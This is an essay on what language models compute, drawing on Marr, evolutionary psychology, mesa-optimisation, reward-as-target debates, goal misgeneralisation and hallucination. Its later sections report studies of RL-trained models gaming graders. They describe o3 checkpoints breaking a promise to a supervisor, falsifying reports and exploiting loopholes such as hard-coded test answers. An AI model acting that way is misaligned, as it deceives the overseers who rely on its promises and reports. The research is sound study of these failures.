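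Even researchers who agree that reasoning evolved disagree about this task. Nettle and Scott-Phillips point out that two competing explanations of the results both accept the main assumptions of evolutionary psychology. Still, Cosmides found a new experimental effect by thinking about a specific adaptive problem. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the cassava result from the general principle that people maximise their fitness.

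### Predicting behaviour from fitness

Many behavioural ecologists start from fitness. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested that a species' varied social systems might all follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. They also quote Austin Hughes, who thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. Biologists can measure how behaviour affects reproduction today, but they can't observe our ancestors.

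The ecologists' method can make precise predictions about animals whose brains we know very little about. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, for example, predicts when an animal should leave a patch of food. Suppose that a bird finds 10√t berries in its first t minutes at a bush, so that berries become harder to find as it stays, and that flying to the next bush takes T minutes. Its overall rate of feeding is

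berries per minute = 10√t / (t + T)

This rate is highest when t equals T. If the bushes are 4 minutes apart, the bird should leave after 4 minutes, having eaten 20 berries. If they are 9 minutes apart, it should stay for 9 minutes and eat 30.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that foraging animals roughly follow the theorem, but they think this needs explaining. They compare it to the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which geologists could explain only once they understood how continents move. To explain the bird's behaviour, we need to know what mechanism determines when it leaves and why selection favoured that mechanism.

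The calculation also maximises berries per minute rather than the number of descendants. Ecologists reasonably assume that faster feeding usually increases fitness, but the prediction comes from the specific task of gathering food quickly. Fitness explains why it makes sense for a bird to do this task well.

Part of the dispute arises because the two groups of researchers ask different questions. Nettle and Scott-Phillips use the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's distinction between how behaviour works and how it contributes to survival and reproduction. Behavioural ecologists mostly study the contribution, while evolutionary psychologists want to know how the mechanisms work and use ideas about the contribution as a guide.

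Hughes was right to worry about explanations that rely on the past, because they can be too easy to invent. Nettle and Scott-Phillips, for example, reject the simple version of a popular explanation for obesity, in which sweet and fatty foods were scarce for our ancestors, so we never evolved a way to limit our appetite for them. They point out that people do have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they eat, and that obesity in Western countries mainly affects the poor, although richer people can afford whatever food they like.

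### Natural tasks and by-products

The vision scientist Barton Anderson thinks that Marr's approach requires evolutionary history even for perception. Marr's top level describes what the brain does in terms of its purpose. Anderson argues that we have to reconstruct the fitness function on which selection acted to know the purpose of a visual ability. Otherwise we can't distinguish natural tasks, which selection shaped vision to do, from by-products.

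Reading, for example, wouldn't be the purpose of vision even if a Bayesian model showed that people recognise printed letters almost as well as possible. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection works far too slowly to have built a complex mechanism for reading in that time.

On Anderson's view, fitness determines which tasks belong in a computational theory, although the brain doesn't compute fitness. This is a reasonable way to separate natural tasks from by-products, but it may require more history than we can recover. Marr made progress on edge detection without reconstructing how sharper vision affected our ancestors' reproduction. Cosmides and Tooby say his approach succeeded in vision because it is intuitively obvious what counts as seeing well. They think history matters more for social behaviour, where our intuitions are less reliable.

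### Several descriptions of a frog's task

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, observes that we can divide an organism into traits in infinitely many ways, and argues that adaptations are its natural parts. But even when we agree that something is an adaptation, we may not be able to infer from its history exactly what task it performs.

For example, the nerve cell in Egan's frog could represent small dark moving things, flies or food. Whenever one of the frog's ancestors caught a fly, all three descriptions fit what it caught, so counting that ancestor's descendants would give no reason to prefer one description over another.

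Shea's view favours food, because getting food established the habit of snapping. But selection favoured eating only because well-fed frogs had more offspring. If we keep asking why snapping was useful, we go from dark specks to food to inclusive fitness, and the history doesn't determine where we should stop.

The kin-detection example suggests where to stop in describing the frog's task. Cosmides and Tooby treat identifying relatives as the task and shared upbringing as a cue to kinship. Similarly, we can treat finding food as the frog's task and small dark movement as the cue. A frog that swallows a pellet then makes the same sort of mistake as a mechanism that classifies an unrelated playmate as a sibling.

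We also have to decide how broadly to define a task. Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this the grain problem, and ask whether avoiding predators and finding a mate are separate problems or two parts of maximising fitness. Biologists have separate theories of social exchange, parental care and so on, and Cosmides and Tooby assumed that the mind would have a separate mechanism for each. Nettle and Scott-Phillips consider this a useful starting assumption, but point out that the mechanisms that evolved may not match biologists' theories one to one.

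### Evolution compared with training

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applies the idea of adaptation executors to language models. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring survival and reproduction, but people doing a maths problem think about the maths, not how the answer will help them have children. Alexander argues that a model shaped by next-token prediction likewise need not be thinking about which token comes next.

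He then admits that the comparison is "slightly off", because it matches evolution with the wrong part of a model's history. Evolution gave people ways of learning from experience. According to a theory called predictive coding, one of the most important of these adjusts the brain to predict what the senses will report next. Alexander therefore compares two nested processes of optimisation:

| | Person | Language model |
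|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models for profit |
| Inner process | Learning, partly by predicting what the senses will report | Training, largely by predicting the next token |
| Result | The circuits of an adult brain | The trained weights |

On this comparison, pretraining is more like a child's learning than like evolution. The comparison is an improvement, although researchers don't yet know how much of human learning works by prediction.

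The corrected comparison also helps explain why some arguments about fitness don't apply to a training objective. An animal's reproductive success depends on everything it does in its life and on a good deal of luck, and nobody can know the total until long after most of its choices. Cosmides and Tooby could therefore argue that no animal can learn by checking its choices against its fitness. In pretraining, the training program checks the network's predictions against the next token and measures the loss at every token, so a document of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 separate scores.

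The loss is also much closer to what the network does than fitness is to what an animal does. The loss directly scores the probabilities a base model outputs, whereas the effect of a frog's tongue and leg movements on its fitness depends on the weather, its rivals and many other things. So "it predicts the next token" describes a base model much better than "it maximises its inclusive fitness" describes a frog, even if neither system represents the criterion that shaped it.

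Reinforcement learning is more like evolution in this respect, because a model may produce thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. A lucky guess can then earn the same reward as careful work, just as a careless animal may happen to leave many offspring.

The other major difference is that developers choose the loss. Tooby and Cosmides point out that engineers build machines for many purposes, while natural selection produces only designs that help to propagate themselves. Developers can pick a different loss, change the training text or add a reward if they don't like the results. We can also ask them why they chose a particular loss. They will probably say they train models to predict text because this produces systems that can answer questions and write programs. Nobody chose inclusive fitness as the criterion for frogs, so there is no similar reason for it.

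## What each answer implies about a model's goals

Developers have reasons for choosing a loss, but the network they train may have no reasons or goals of its own. It is easy to think otherwise, because Marr wrote that a computational theory should state the goal of a computation. We could then argue as follows:

1. The computational level states the goal of a system's computation.
2. The goal of a language model's computation is to predict the next token.
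3. So a language model wants to predict the next token well, and will act to bring this about.

Even someone who accepts both premises should reject the conclusion, because "goal" changes meaning. In the premises, a goal is what a process is for, whereas in the conclusion it is something an agent pursues, adjusting what it does to the circumstances to reach the same result. A cash register has a goal only in the first sense. It is for adding up prices, but it does nothing to stop a shopkeeper from unplugging it halfway through a bill.

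### What training selects for and what a system pursues

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call these a system's purpose and its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because somebody searched through possible designs for one that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A neural network could be an optimiser, but image classifiers generally are not.

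"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the criterion that training uses, which for a base model is the loss. If training happens to produce a network that is itself an optimiser, the criterion in the network's own search is its mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below". The behavioural objective is what the system appears to be optimising when observed from outside.

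These objectives can differ without affecting the agent's score in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things will both earn full reward. We can tell them apart only in a maze with blue doors and a red object. By then training is over, and the agent's choices depend on the objective it learned, not on the reward function.

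Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean making a network's own objective match the training objective. "Outer alignment" means making the training objective match what the developers want, which is hard when raters approve of convincing falsehoods.

### Would a predictor make its text easier to predict?

janus, who wrote the essay on simulators, proposed a way to think about whether a base model pursues prediction as an agent would. An agent that valued predicting text correctly should try to make the text easier to predict. It should also take chances to become a better predictor, and it should resist interruption. janus argued that we have no reason to expect any of this from ordinary pretraining, because pretraining never rewards a model for the consequences of its outputs.

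We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose half of all documents that reach a certain point in a song lyric continue with a repetitive chorus and half with a new verse. Over the next 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.05 in the chorus and 3 in the verse, so the total loss is 5 for the chorus and 300 for the verse.

| Probability the model gives the chorus | Expected loss at the fork in pretraining | Expected later loss if the document decides what follows | Expected later loss if the model's own choice decides |
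|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 152.5 | 152.5 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 152.5 | 34.5 |
| 99% | 2.31 | 152.5 | 8.0 |

In pretraining, the document determines what comes next, so favouring the chorus raises the loss at the point where the text could go either way and doesn't reduce the loss on later tokens. An agent that controlled the text and cared about its total loss would choose the chorus almost every time.

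Pretraining does encourage one kind of forethought. A transformer reuses what it computed at earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training shapes the earlier computations partly to improve those later predictions. But this only prepares the network for whatever text arrives, and doesn't reward it for changing that text.

The argument concerns what training encourages, so it can't rule out that a network acquires a preference by accident. Evidence of such a preference would also be easy to misread. For example, base models often repeat themselves, which makes their text very easy to predict, but each repetition may just be a reasonable prediction, since a document that has repeated a sentence five times will probably repeat it again. Likewise, if a base model continues a story in which a robot begs its owner not to switch it off, it is predicting a familiar kind of scene. We would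 have better evidence that a model pursued prediction as a goal if it gave up accuracy on the current token to make later tokens easier to predict.

### When training rewards consequences

The assumption behind janus's argument doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, which rewards whole replies the model writes. Suppose an assistant works out 347 × 28 by first writing 2,776 (347 × 8). The reward doesn't depend on that number directly, but writing it makes the model more likely to end with the correct answer, 9,716, so training makes the model more likely to write 2,776.

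Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that because of this kind of difference, systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning, which learn to match given answers, are not. Both learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether an output is useful for what comes later, so it can produce systems that exploit the effects of their own outputs. By this standard, training on checked answers or passed tests can produce an agent. Pretraining and training on demonstrations don't, because both score the model on tokens that somebody else has already supplied.

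We still need to know what such an agent pursues. Reward is the obvious candidate, but in 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program updates the weights after each reply like this:

change in weights ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log Q(reply | prompt)

Here r is the reward, b is the average reward for that prompt, and the last term is the direction of weight change that makes the reply more probable. If b is 0.5, a reply with a reward of 1 becomes more probable and a reply with a reward of 0 becomes less probable. The reward determines only the size and sign of the update. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to represent reward.

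Turner imagines training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but this gives it no reason to press the button. If it cares about tidying, it may even have a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons could make it stop tidying.

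Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by binning rubbish, training favours binning rubbish as much as it favours earning reward. Natural selection likewise favoured fitness but produced adaptation executors, organisms that carry out evolved behaviours rather than pursue fitness itself.

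*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward. Gwern and Turner may partly be talking about different algorithms. Turner's 2022 essay addressed methods like the one above, whereas an algorithm that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, because its designers built it to.

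Turner's argument is harder to apply to language models than to the robot. The robot starts out with no idea of reward, so training at first has no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. A pretrained model has already learned about graders and tests from text. It can write "the grader will probably check this" in its reasoning from the start of reinforcement learning, and if the reply scores well, training will make such reasoning more common. Turner has since accepted this point and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than the essay suggested, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that mainly pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

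To refute Turner, we would need a model that reliably prefers getting the reward to doing the task when it can't do both. Cheating on tests doesn't establish that preference. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models on four kinds of game with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. But when a model writes a program that stores the expected answers instead of computing them, it may be following a habit that happened to earn reward.

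### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can learn a goal other than the one its reward function specifies, even if the reward function is exactly what the developers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The program generated new levels throughout training but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

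The agent became good at reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent remained skilful but pursued the wrong goal. If it had run into the first enemy, that would have been a failure of capability.

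The team then tried to identify the agent's goal. Their training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This suggested that the agent had learned to seek the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the team made a wall that the character could pass through. If the actor was also seeking the wall, the character should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

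The reward was for coins, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and the actor moved right. On the training levels, all three led to the same behaviour. The critic represented value, but its estimates didn't predict what the agent would do. This is a problem for attempts to discover a system's goal by finding the part of it that represents value.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent that had seen coins throughout the rightmost 20% of a level in training went on to collect them anywhere.

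If the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in 2% of CoinRun levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.2 of a possible average reward of 10. When such levels are rare enough, the loss is too small for training to correct reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this result. It also proves that training avoids this failure if it minimises the agent's largest expected shortfall instead of maximising its average reward. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin falls short by up to 10 points on that level, however rare such levels are.

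### Goals that last from one stage of training to the next

Language models are trained in several stages, and we might expect the last one to determine their goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on small agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

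Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. But they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should reach A before B 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should reach A before C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the others.

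After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the object from the first stage, even when these features had no part in the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it and taught the agent less about the new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing. These agents learned from pictures of mazes rather than text, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it counts against the assumption that we can infer a model's goals from its latest objective.

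### What the grader wants

The most direct evidence about language models comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The study examined whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. We usually can't tell from behaviour, because a good grader rewards what users and developers want.

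So they changed what the model believed. They took two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents stated that graders prefer a compact way of building lists in Python and that users prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, the documents stated the reverse. The researchers then set both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

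gap = R(grader prefers compact, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer compact)

R is the proportion of programs that use the compact style. A positive gap means the model's output favors the grader's preference. The researchers needed both preferences because, when they changed only one, models generalized that preference to everyone else.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The measurements mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

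Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. None had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either of them and an imaginary European law, so the change was specific to the grader rather than a general increase in obedience.

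They also tested something more serious than programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | After documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task | After documents stating that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
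| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. So its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers found the same pattern in a task that tempts a model to falsify reports.

In a simpler test of this conflict, the user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test. The late checkpoint followed hints labelled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't obeying just any stray instruction. It sometimes followed the reward hints even after a warning that doing so would be misaligned. The released version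 of o3 did so less often.

These results count against a strong form of Turner's prediction, because answering 4 to a request for an odd number comes close to choosing reward over the task. But the results support Turner's claim that reward doesn't become a goal by definition, since the early checkpoint also received rewards and its honesty depended much less on the grader. Training seems to have produced this tendency gradually, in a model that had already learned what graders were.

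The results also don't show why the late checkpoint sides with the grader. It might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or because approval protects something else it cares about, for example by making developers less likely to change the model. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that nobody can yet distinguish them reliably in a model like this, because it reasons at such length about what a test is for. The difference matters a great deal when there is no longer a grader, because a model that was protecting another aim could then start to act on it.

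### Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask what a system really pursues. On his view, we take the intentional stance towards a system when we assume it has beliefs and goals and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. If this works better than the other descriptions available to us, as it does when we assume a chess computer wants to win, then the system really has those goals, and we needn't look for anything further inside it.

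Langosco and colleagues used a precise version of this idea. They compared two explanations of a route through a small grid. One is that an agent was heading for some particular square. The other is that a "device" was following a fixed list of responses. The comparison depends on how probable each explanation makes the observed route:

| Behaviour in the grid | −log probability if an agent | −log probability if a device | Probability that it is an agent |
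|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck when its starting point moves | 72 | 69 | about 7% |

In the middle row, the agent explanation makes the route several million times as probable as the device explanation does. By this test, a system that goes to the wrong place is just as much an agent as one that goes to the right place. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything much more complicated than a grid, and we have to choose the candidate goals beforehand.

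The intentional stance is less strict than Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it allows a system to have a goal without an internal search. In CoinRun, for example, "it is trying to go right" predicts the agent's behaviour however the network produces it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes a position between these two and considers both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

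Applying the stance to a chatbot is harder, because we have to decide what system we are predicting. *What are large language models doing* (Frankish, 2024) points out that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and think the other person may know it. We can often predict a chatbot's replies by supposing that it wants to help. But if a user asks it to play a salesman, we predict its replies better by supposing that the salesman wants to sell a car, and the same network may then play the customer too. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) contrasts a technology that passes on what people have written, like a library, with something that has attitudes of its own, like a librarian. A network that plays both the salesman and the customer looks more like a library, although we may be able to predict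 each character as well as we could predict a librarian.

### Who or what has the goal

The four answers attribute goals to different things:

| What the model computes | What has the goal | Evidence that the network itself pursues something |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | The developers, who want low loss | It gives up accuracy now to make later text easier to predict |
| Its learned function | Nothing, unless the function is best described as pursuing something | Its outputs keep leading to the same result when circumstances change |
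| A task | The users and developers who want the task done | It finds new ways to do the task when the usual way fails, even if no reward depends on it |
| What a character would say | The character, such as the Assistant | The same aim appears whichever character it is simulating |

The late o3 checkpoint promises not to use the editing tool and then uses it. If the model is a predictor, janus's argument gives us no reason to attribute this to a wish to predict well, and reinforcement learning has also rewarded the model for things other than prediction. If we describe the learned function instead, we can accurately say that the probability of breaking the promise depends on what the documents stated about the grader. The same would be true of a network with the same weights and a different history. Whether this pattern amounts to a goal depends on how widely it holds.

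Someone who thinks the model computes a task has to say whose task it is. The supervisor wants the promise kept, and the grader rewards a finished program. Developers presumably want the program finished honestly, but the experiment is evidence that training didn't reliably give the model that goal.

On the simulation view, training may have refined a character who cares more about passing tests than about keeping promises. The persona selection model predicts this if a willingness to break promises earned high scores, just as training on insecure code brought out a malicious character. But the results fit equally well if the network has acquired its own aim, which it would pursue through any character. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the measurement while the model plays a careless student, an honest accountant or a customer with no test to pass. If the model's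 beliefs about the grader affected all of these characters equally, it would be hard to argue that only the Assistant wanted the reward.

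## What each answer implies about a model's competences

Claims about what a model is good at depend on a standard of success, and each of the four answers supplies a different one. For example, if an o3 checkpoint promises not to use a tool and then uses it to finish its program, it has done well by the grader's standard but badly by the supervisor's.

### A falsehood that people often write

Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. Suppose that 60% of documents containing the words "The only man-made object visible from the Moon is" continue with "the Great Wall of China". A base model that gives this continuation a probability of 60% has predicted the text as well as possible, but an assistant that tells a schoolchild the claim is true has answered wrongly. If we know only the learned function, we can't call the 60% right or wrong.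 On the simulation view, the right continuation depends on who is speaking, since a well-informed Assistant should correct the claim but an ill-informed character in a novel might repeat it.

A model can also do the task well but predict people's choices poorly. For example, an even chance of £10 is worth £5 on average, but plenty of people would take a certain £4 instead. Ku and colleagues report that models that reason step by step choose between gambles almost completely rationally. When researchers ask models what people will choose, however, the models predict much more rational choices than people actually make.

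### Why a good predictor invents birthdays

Some of the falsehoods a model produces appear in none of its training documents. When asked for the birthday of a little-known person, for example, a model may give a precise date that it has no evidence for. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors, which pretraining would produce even if every statement in the training text were true.

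Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random, and the model has to tell them apart. Let V be the number of possible valid statements and E the number of possible errors. We can turn any language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then, in the simplest case,

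share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability of the statements the judge accepts under the model and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, just scaling the model's probabilities for these statements up or down would lower its loss.

For a person whose birthday the training text never mentions, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. That is correct for all the false dates and incorrect for the true one, which makes the error rate on the test 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is zero. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's statements about this birthday will be false.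 A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the bound is very close to the true rate.

Models seldom misspell common words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share not yet seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

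Assigning a probability of 1/365 to each date is the best forecast of a birthday without more information. The falsehood appears when the program draws one date and prints it without its probability. Declining to answer would usually be a worse prediction, because nearly every biography that contains the words "She was born on" continues with a date. A model that moved 90% of its probability to "an unknown date" would add about 2.3 to its loss wherever a date followed.

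The argument doesn't show that every language system must hallucinate. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly.

| What the model computes | The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | An invented birthday |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | A success, if people write it as often as the model predicts | A sound forecast, from which the program drew a false date |
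| Its learned function | Neither a success nor a failure | Neither a success nor a failure |
| A task, such as answering correctly | A failure | A failure, since the model should have admitted it didn't know |
| What a character would say | A failure for a well-informed Assistant | A failure for an honest Assistant, but not for a bluffer |

### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage it. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that work like this, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repair). A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so developers who want a high score have a reason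 to train their models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing tests instead of adding new tests for hallucination. The instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only above the stated confidence. If t is 75%, a mistake costs three points:

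| Chance of being right | Expected score under the usual grading | Expected score if a mistake costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The two columns define different tasks. A model that always guesses is good at the first, passing exams, but may be bad at the second, which is closer to what someone wants from an adviser.

The wording of a model's answer is a poor guide to how reliable the answer is. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used hedges such as "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, a reader who relied on hedging to tell them apart would succeed only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of the questions left out something essential, such as whom or what they were about. Of the 471 answers the models attempted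 to these questions, only 27 first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap.

A model might have usable information about its own uncertainty that its wording doesn't convey. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how researchers look for it by asking the model how confident it is, repeating a question and counting the answers, or reading the probability the model assigns to "True". If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 tries, the second method puts its confidence at about 95%. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably measures confidence, even if models have it. They also cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could give well-calibrated estimates just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That would be enough if the task is to give users reliable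 odds, but it wouldn't show that the model was reporting a state of its own.

### Competence and performance

A wrong answer may be the fault of the test, though so far we have taken it as evidence about what a model can do. Ku and colleagues therefore apply the distinction between competence and performance to models. They report that some models chose well between gambles when they could reason first, but when they couldn't, they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether.

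A poor prompt can also hide an ability. In earlier studies, language models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with some examples, and it then did better than the people had.

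A test may also demand something unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model can tell good grammar from bad, we could compare the probabilities it gives to "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". We could also show it both sentences and ask which is better English, but then the model must also understand a question about language. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) made comparisons like this for grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models scored lower when the method demanded more, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters or less training. Developmental psychologists have the same problem with young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the instructions.

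Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), think that researchers too often overlook such obstacles because they wouldn't hinder a human adult. They also describe a second bias, denying that a model has an ability because its method differs from ours. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the length of a line by rotating curves instead of counting characters, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that it lacks the ability.

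The method still matters if it fails where ours would succeed. A network that has learned something like quus gives the right answers to small sums, but we can tell from its method that it will get large ones wrong. So an unfamiliar method can be a reason to describe an ability more narrowly, though not to deny it.

### When it is fair to blame the test

If any failure can be blamed on the test, then no failure counts against a claim of competence. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance which of the test's demands is causing the failures, then removing that demand and checking whether the score rises.

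Researchers who use an easier test also have to check that the model isn't passing it by luck or because the prompt contains part of the solution. Suppose a model has learned 20% of the answers to a quiz. It scores 20% if it has to write the answers, but about 60% if it chooses between two options, because it guesses half of the remaining questions correctly. The extra 40 points aren't evidence of hidden knowledge. If a prompt asks for 347 × 28 and supplies the values of 347 × 8 and 347 × 20, the model only has to add them, so a correct answer isn't evidence that it can multiply.

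Which demands count as unrelated depends on what we think the model computes. If it predicts text, its probabilities are the performance we care about, and having to answer a question about them is an unrelated demand. If it is an assistant, answering questions is its task. Similarly, a tutor who can pick the better of two explanations but can't write one is not competent, even though writing is harder than choosing.

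On the simulation view, a model's wrong answer may also come from the character it is playing. If a user asks a model to play a nine-year-old and it replies that 347 × 28 is 9,616, the mistake is evidence about the child's ability rather than the network's. To show that the network can multiply, we would need to see it answer correctly as another character.

### Whether better prediction brings better performance

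Although predicting text and doing tasks have different standards, a model that gets better at one may also get better at the other. Pachocki thinks the link is close enough to use perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) to compare developers and set shared safety standards. The rates Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI's own code mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose about 2% a year until early 2026 and has risen about 17% a year since.

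These figures don't show how often the models can write a program that works. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the measure captures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks what people see models do. Ivanov quantified this relationship across 19 open reasoning models. The base model's loss and the finished model's release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in a broad index of capabilities, and it made little difference whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. Both predictors were necessary, since a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher at the same loss.

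Models' abilities can differ even when their pretraining loss is nearly the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference it attributes largely to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI's loss was barely changing in April 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast then, around the time reasoning models appeared.

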